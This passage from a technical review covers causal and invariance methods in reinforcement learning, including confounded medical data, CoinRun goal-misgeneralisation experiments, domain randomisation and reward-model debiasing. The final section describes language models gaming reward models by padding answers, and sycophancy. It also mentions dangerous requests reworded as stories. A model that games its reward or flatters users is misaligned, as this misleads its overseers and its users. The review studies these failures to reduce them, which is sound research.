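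No set of features passed the test of full invariance at the 5 per cent level. Five passed the test of effect invariance:

| Features in the set | p-value |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.61 |
| Time of day, variation in step count | 0.58 |
| Variation in step count | 0.53 |
| Time of day, location | 0.09 |
| Time of day, location, variation in step count | 0.08 |

Every set that included a person's level of app use had a p-value near zero, so the effect of a suggestion at a given level of use apparently differed from person to person. The first and third sets have no feature in common, so ICP's intersection rule would return no features, but a policy needs only one good set. Passing the test is weak evidence, especially for the last two sets, because the test may have failed to detect a difference. The analysis also treated each person's decisions as independent over time.

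The trial was over, so the researchers could not try a policy on new people. In simulations based on the trial data, a policy that used an effect-invariant set generalised better to a person left out of training than one that used all the features.

### Hidden causes of the decisions themselves

In HeartSteps, a random number generator made the decisions, so no hidden variable could have influenced them. Doctors often know things that the records omit, and this knowledge can influence their decisions. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) addresses this problem for sequences of decisions.

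The starting point is a well-known example about kidney stones. The following numbers are invented. Half the patients have large stones, and doctors give treatment a to 80 per cent of these patients and 20 per cent of the others. Everyone else receives treatment b.

| Treatment | Recovery, small stones | Recovery, large stones | Recovery in the records | Recovery if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
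| a | 90% | 70% | 74% | 80% |
| b | 80% | 60% | 76% | 70% |

As in the clinic example, the better treatment looks worse in the records because it goes mostly to the harder cases. An analyst who knew the stone sizes could correct this by averaging the recovery rates for small and large stones with equal weight, which gives the last column.

Lu and colleagues want to make the same correction when the confounder is missing from the records. They assume a hidden factor u that stays constant during an episode, such as a patient's social and economic circumstances. A neural network learns a model in which u and a changing hidden state z together produce the observations, actions and rewards. The learner then predicts the reward of an action as

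p(r | z, do(a)) = ∫ p(r | z, a, u) p(u) du.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would use p(r | z, a), which gives more weight to the values of u that usually accompany action a. Once the model is ready, an actor-critic algorithm (a policy gradient method that also learns to estimate values) trains a policy on it.

The learned u is the weak point, because the correction works only if the recorded data determine how u relates to the other variables. Lu and colleagues argue from earlier results that the data do so approximately, but they acknowledge that a variational autoencoder, the type of network they use, is not guaranteed to find the true model. In the earlier example of the room with the lamp and the blind, a false set of hidden variables fit the data perfectly.

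The method did better than the same algorithm without the correction on modified versions of standard control tasks and MNIST. The logged actions in these tests depended only on the confounder. Doctors also respond to the patient's changing condition, so medical records would be harder to model. The 2023 survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* notes that most research concerns hidden confounding that can be identified from the data, which may not be possible in some real situations.

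### Proximal learning

A more recent approach avoids having to reconstruct the hidden variable. Proximal learning uses proxies, which are recorded variables that carry some information about it. The kidney stone example shows how this can work. Suppose the records omit the size of the stone but include the patient's pain and the result of a blurry scan. For patients on treatment a, the analyst sees the following:

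| Reported pain | Recovered | Scan suggests a large stone |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 72% | 74% |
| Mild | 80% | 50% |

The analyst looks for two scores, l for scans that suggest a large stone and s for the others, whose average in each row equals the recovery rate:

- 0.74l + 0.26s = 0.72;
- 0.50l + 0.50s = 0.80.

The solution is l ≈ 0.63 and s ≈ 0.97. If half of all patients have scans that suggest a large stone, the average score across all patients is 0.80, which is the correct recovery rate under do(a). The uncorrected records give 0.74. The rule that assigns the scores is called a bridge function.

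This works only if pain is related to recovery and to the scan only through the stone's size, and if the treatment doesn't affect the scan. The equations must also have a single solution. If pain were unrelated to the stone's size, the two rows would be identical, leaving one equation for two unknowns. If it were only weakly related, the rows would be nearly identical, and small sampling errors could change the scores greatly.

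*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) applies this approach to decision processes in which a hidden context influences the logged data. Under an invertibility condition on the proxies, which corresponds to the equations having a single solution, the method recovers the expected rewards from recorded states, actions and rewards alone. It combines these rewards with a transition model that averages over the behaviour of the logging policy. An agent can plan in the resulting substitute MDP, provided its policy depends only on the recorded state. The method corrects the rewards but not the transitions, so the plan's real performance also depends on how closely the averaged transitions match those under the new policy.

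*Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns confounded POMDPs, where bridge functions can identify both rewards and transitions. Estimating these functions takes two stages, and using separate data for each stage wastes part of the sample. Cross-fitting divides the data into parts and rotates their roles so that every record contributes to both stages. This uses the data more efficiently but requires the same assumptions about the proxies.

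### An application to recommendations

Online shops and video sites have large logs of what they recommended and how users responded. *Policy-Guided Causal State Representation for Offline Reinforcement Learning Recommendation* (2025) presents PGCR, a method for deciding which parts of a user's state to keep. A part counts as causally relevant if changing it would change the reward, which reflects the user's satisfaction. For example, a viewer's taste for comedies might be relevant and the model of their phone irrelevant.

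PGCR has two stages. The first trains a policy to select features. This policy produces modified states that keep the relevant parts and change the rest. Its training reward uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one probability distribution must shift to match another, to estimate how much each part affects the user's response. The second stage learns a state representation from the selected parts, which the recommendation policy then uses.

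The study reports significantly better recommendations and includes a proof that interventions identify the causal effects. But a log contains no responses to altered states, so the estimated effects are only as good as the model or simulator that supplies those responses. "Relevant" here means relevant to the reward in general, so a feature can qualify even if its effect differs between groups of users.

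### What logged data cannot show

Researchers seldom get to deploy a policy learned from logs, so they have to estimate its value. A common estimate for a single decision reweights the logged rewards by the ratio used in the invariance test:

V(π) ≈ average of R × π(a | x) / π₀(a | x).

If π₀ never took an action that the new policy favours, the log contains no records of that action to reweight. Favoured actions that π₀ rarely took are also a problem, because their few records receive very large weights.

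The difficulty grows with the number of decisions, because the ratios multiply. Suppose a new policy always takes one action in each situation, and the logging policy took that action half the time. Over 10 decisions, only one logged episode in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout, so a log of 10,000 episodes would contain about 10 useful ones. A learned model of the task can use the others, but its errors carry over into the estimated value.

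More data of the same kind would not correct for hidden causes of the decisions. In the kidney stone example, reweighting by how often each treatment occurs would still rank treatment b first, however many patients the log contained. This error can't be detected from the records alone, because the same records could come from a clinic where treatment b is better and the doctors choose at random. Proxies can help, but the analyst has to justify the assumptions about them from knowledge of the clinic.

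Holding out one environment at a time provides some evidence about new environments, but only ones that resemble those in the log. The log is not enough to check whether an invariance will hold at a hospital that contributed no records.

The warfarin researchers could score every dose because their data set included each patient's optimal dose, which ordinary medical records do not. Lu and colleagues used simulated tasks, and the HeartSteps researchers used simulations based on a randomised trial. None of the three studies used a learned policy to make actual decisions for new patients or users.

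## Varied training data as an alternative to causal methods

A designer with a simulator can generate new data instead of correcting old records. The designer could therefore remove spurious correlations more simply, by varying the training conditions so widely that the correlations disappear and then training in the ordinary way. In the DomainBed results, no invariance method clearly beat ordinary training, which gives some reason to take this idea seriously.

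### How many levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how much training variety agents need, using CoinRun, a platform game they designed for the purpose. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting obstacles. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

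They trained PPO agents on different numbers of levels, each for 256 million steps, and tested them on new levels. The table shows the percentage of test levels the agents solved with each of two image-processing networks.

| Training levels | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 97.8 |
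| New level in every episode | 90.0 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved over 99 per cent of those levels but only about two thirds of new ones. The larger network did better after training on 2,000 levels than the smaller one did after 16,000, so the variety an agent needs also depends on its network.

Agents needed more training levels in RandomMazes, where they see only the area around them and have to remember the rest. With a recurrent network, they solved 68.1 per cent of new mazes after training on 1,000, 93.1 per cent after 32,000 and 99.1 per cent after 128,000. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that having to remember makes generalisation harder, although the two games also differ in other ways.

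Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to do about as well on new levels as on the training levels. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, which roughly imitates the usual training on Atari games. These agents learned to complete the first several levels in most games, but when the levels came in random order, they turned out to have learned almost nothing of general use.

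In all these experiments, the same generator produced the training and test levels. In CoinRun, it always placed the coin at the far right, so an agent could solve nearly every test level without learning to recognise the coin.

### When the coin moves

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested this by putting the coin in random places. Agents trained on the usual levels still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

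Adding more training levels does not solve the problem if the coin is in the same place in all of them. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always on the right. In levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent got it 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. It may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding hazards. In some levels, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

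Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation became much less common when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, and that higher percentages reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Training therefore doesn't always have to include the test conditions.

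The amount of variation needed in the training data differs between tasks. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarging that region. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

They suggest that invariant predictors might help, but did not test any. If the coin is at the end of every level in every environment, "run right" is optimal in all of them, so it satisfies the IRM condition. An invariance method would need some levels with the coin elsewhere, and ordinary training already improves greatly with such levels. Invariance also helps less here than in the regression example because the coin's usual position, unlike X₂, gives no extra information once the agent can see the coin.

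Another experiment shows that relying on real causes is not always enough for a policy to generalise. Agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A key does help to open a chest, but its usefulness depends on how many chests remain, and the training levels gave the agents little reason to learn this.

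### Colour, shape and earlier goals

Sometimes the training data don't specify which feature defines the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* examined over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the task and concluded that they detected the goal through one colour channel. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and the preference could change with the random seed alone.

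In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. Their agents moved through randomly generated mazes towards an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million. This gave 108 agents, or 298 including those that also saw irrelevant objects during training.

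Brown and Young then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that had never been part of a goal. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For each agent, the researchers used the Elo system from chess to give every object a single score, fitted to three quarters of the agent's results. Leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

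Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. Langosco's agent preferred colour, so neither preference is universal.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for it and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses had a much weaker preference for the cross shape than one trained only on red crosses.

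### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with 10 numbers in place of the 4.8 million parameters of the real network. A vector w holds the 10 numbers. Another vector φ lists an object's colour and shape, and the object's value is

v = φ · Sw,

where the matrix S describes how easily the agents learn each feature and how much they confuse it with others. If the goal g is the only object in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching it is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). With two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second and neither are proportional to e raised to the first value, e raised to the second value, and 1.

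The simulation adjusts w to increase the probability of reaching the training goal, plus τ times the entropy of the outcome. The entropy term stops the value from growing without limit, and training would eventually settle at v = 1/τ. The value of any other object φ′ then changes by

(1/τ − v₀) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g),

where v₀ is the goal's value before training and φ_g lists its features. The first factor measures how much the agent still has to learn, and the second measures how similar the two objects are.

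The table uses the published values of S and τ to illustrate the effect of training history. It gives each feature's contribution to an object's value, assuming that all values start at zero and each stage of training runs to completion. The fitted model instead starts slightly below zero and takes 100 steps per stage.

| Training goals | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
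| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on red diamonds, the agent already somewhat prefers a red cross because it is red. The second stage therefore has less to change, and the value of the cross shape reaches only 0.36 instead of 0.97. The value of diamonds hardly falls because nothing in the second stage discourages the agent from pursuing them.

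Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 parameters to all the agents. The table compares their method with simpler ones by the average KL divergence between predicted and actual choices, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Method | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of the goals | 0.153 | 0.202 |
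| Same, using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Earlier goals clearly improve the predictions, but their order adds little on average. Excluding near-ties, the method predicted the agents' preferred object in 88 per cent of pairs, or 79 per cent after the researchers removed episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The method comes fairly close to 0.125, the lowest score possible for any method that adds up separate values for colour and shape, even one fitted directly to each agent's choices.

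Each training history was run with only one random seed, which is a weakness because the seed alone changed preferences in the earlier study of colour and shape. The experiments also used only PPO and one type of network. But they show that variety spread over successive stages has different effects from variety within one stage. A designer who trains an agent on one misleading correlation and later on another can't assume that the second stage will erase what the agent learned in the first. Agents trained on more features pursued more kinds of objects.

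### Domain randomisation as an intervention

Robotics researchers often vary their simulators deliberately, a practice called domain randomisation. The designer chooses settings ξ, such as friction or wall colour, and a distribution from which to draw them. In the form given by *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E_ξ[G(π, ξ)],

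where G(π, ξ) is the policy's expected return under the settings ξ.

Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, interpret this as a set of interventions. Suppose the kitchens with blue wallpaper always have dirty plates. If the simulator instead chooses the wallpaper at random, it replaces the wallpaper's usual mechanism, and

P(dirty | blue) = P(dirty).

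The wallpaper no longer helps to predict the plates, so ordinary training doesn't favour using it, unless the two happen to correlate in a small sample. According to Mozifian and colleagues, the variations don't have to look realistic, but they must cover the features that vary in the real world.

Domain randomisation and IRM both need irrelevant features to vary while the relation that matters stays the same, so neither can detect a correlation that is identical throughout training. However, domain randomisation requires somebody to identify the irrelevant feature and control it, while IRM only needs data sets in which the strength of the correlation differs, as in Coloured MNIST.

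Domain randomisation maximises only the average return, so it also lacks IRM's constraint. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that an agent trained with random backgrounds earned very different returns on different backgrounds, which suggests it had learned a different policy for each. A penalty that encouraged consistent behaviour made the agent more stable and improved generalisation. Mozifian and colleagues found that adding an explicit invariance objective worked better than randomisation alone, both for transfer between simulators and for transferring a reaching policy from a simulated robot arm to a real one. These small experiments are evidence for combining the two approaches, since the extra objective also relied on varied data.

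An average can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose the coin is placed randomly in 2 per cent of levels, and an agent that always runs right gets it in 59 per cent of those. If the agent succeeds in all other levels, it loses only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8 per cent, of the maximum average reward. The incentive to look for the coin is therefore small, although it was evidently strong enough in Langosco's experiment.

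*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their worst-case regret rather than maximise their average return. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own. An agent that misses a reachable coin has high regret in that level, however rare the level is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when an agent approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case expected regret. In grid worlds, existing methods that choose training levels by regret were more robust than domain randomisation, although they did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. This approach uses varied data without a causal model or an invariance constraint.

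The choice of distribution matters too. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) notes that most successful applications of domain randomization used real-world data to choose the distribution, so the designers already knew something about the conditions the robot would face.

According to *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), domain randomisation tends to produce overly cautious policies when the dynamics or rewards vary widely. A robot that can't tell whether the floor is icy may have to walk slowly on every floor. Invariance wouldn't solve this, because the best action depends on the ice. The robot needs a representation of its history that keeps evidence of how slippery the floor is.

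To address policy confounding, the designer has to vary the agent's route as well as the scenery. In the Frozen T-Maze, noisy actions and old data in the replay buffer provided varied routes. Random actions also improved generalisation in CoinRun, more than any of the standard methods for reducing overfitting that Cobbe and colleagues tried.

### Larger models and reward models

Most tests of causal methods in reinforcement learning use much less varied data than these benchmarks. The 11 test environments that da Costa Cunha and colleagues built for causal reinforcement learning include versions of CartPole, Blackjack and simple bandits. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) uses more varied data, training a causal model on 500 CoinRun levels and testing it on harder ones. The model's reconstructed images included newly introduced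 enemies that were absent from the other methods' reconstructions. But ordinary agents needed well over 500 levels before they began to generalise reliably, so it is unclear whether the causal model would still have an advantage over an agent trained on 10,000.

Much of the recent work on spurious correlations in language models concerns reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and its scores are then the reward for training the language model by reinforcement learning. If people tend to choose longer answers because these are often more complete, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers.

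*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward model to give the same score when irrelevant features of an answer change. The paper reports less bias towards long answers and less sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among other improvements. As with domain randomisation, someone has to decide which features are irrelevant. This is difficult for length, since one proof may be longer than another because it leaves out fewer steps.

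*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) instead tries to recover the hidden variables that reflect people's real preferences and trains the reward model only on those. It proves that these variables are identifiable under its assumptions and reports more robust reward models on artificial and text data. As in other work on causal representations, the guarantee holds only if real data satisfy the assumptions. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has a similar aim and targets features such as length and style.

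*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea behind IRM more directly, using different ways of expressing the same intention as its environments. For example, a user might ask for dangerous instructions in a plain question or as part of a story, and a safe model should recognise the intention in both. Rewording requests is also an easy way to make ordinary training data more varied, so a fair test of the invariance objective would include a model trained on the same reworded requests without it.

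None of these studies directly compares a causal objective with more varied training, with equal resources, in a large pretrained robot policy or language-model agent. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere, but the direct evidence above that an invariance objective improves on varied data alone comes from much smaller systems.
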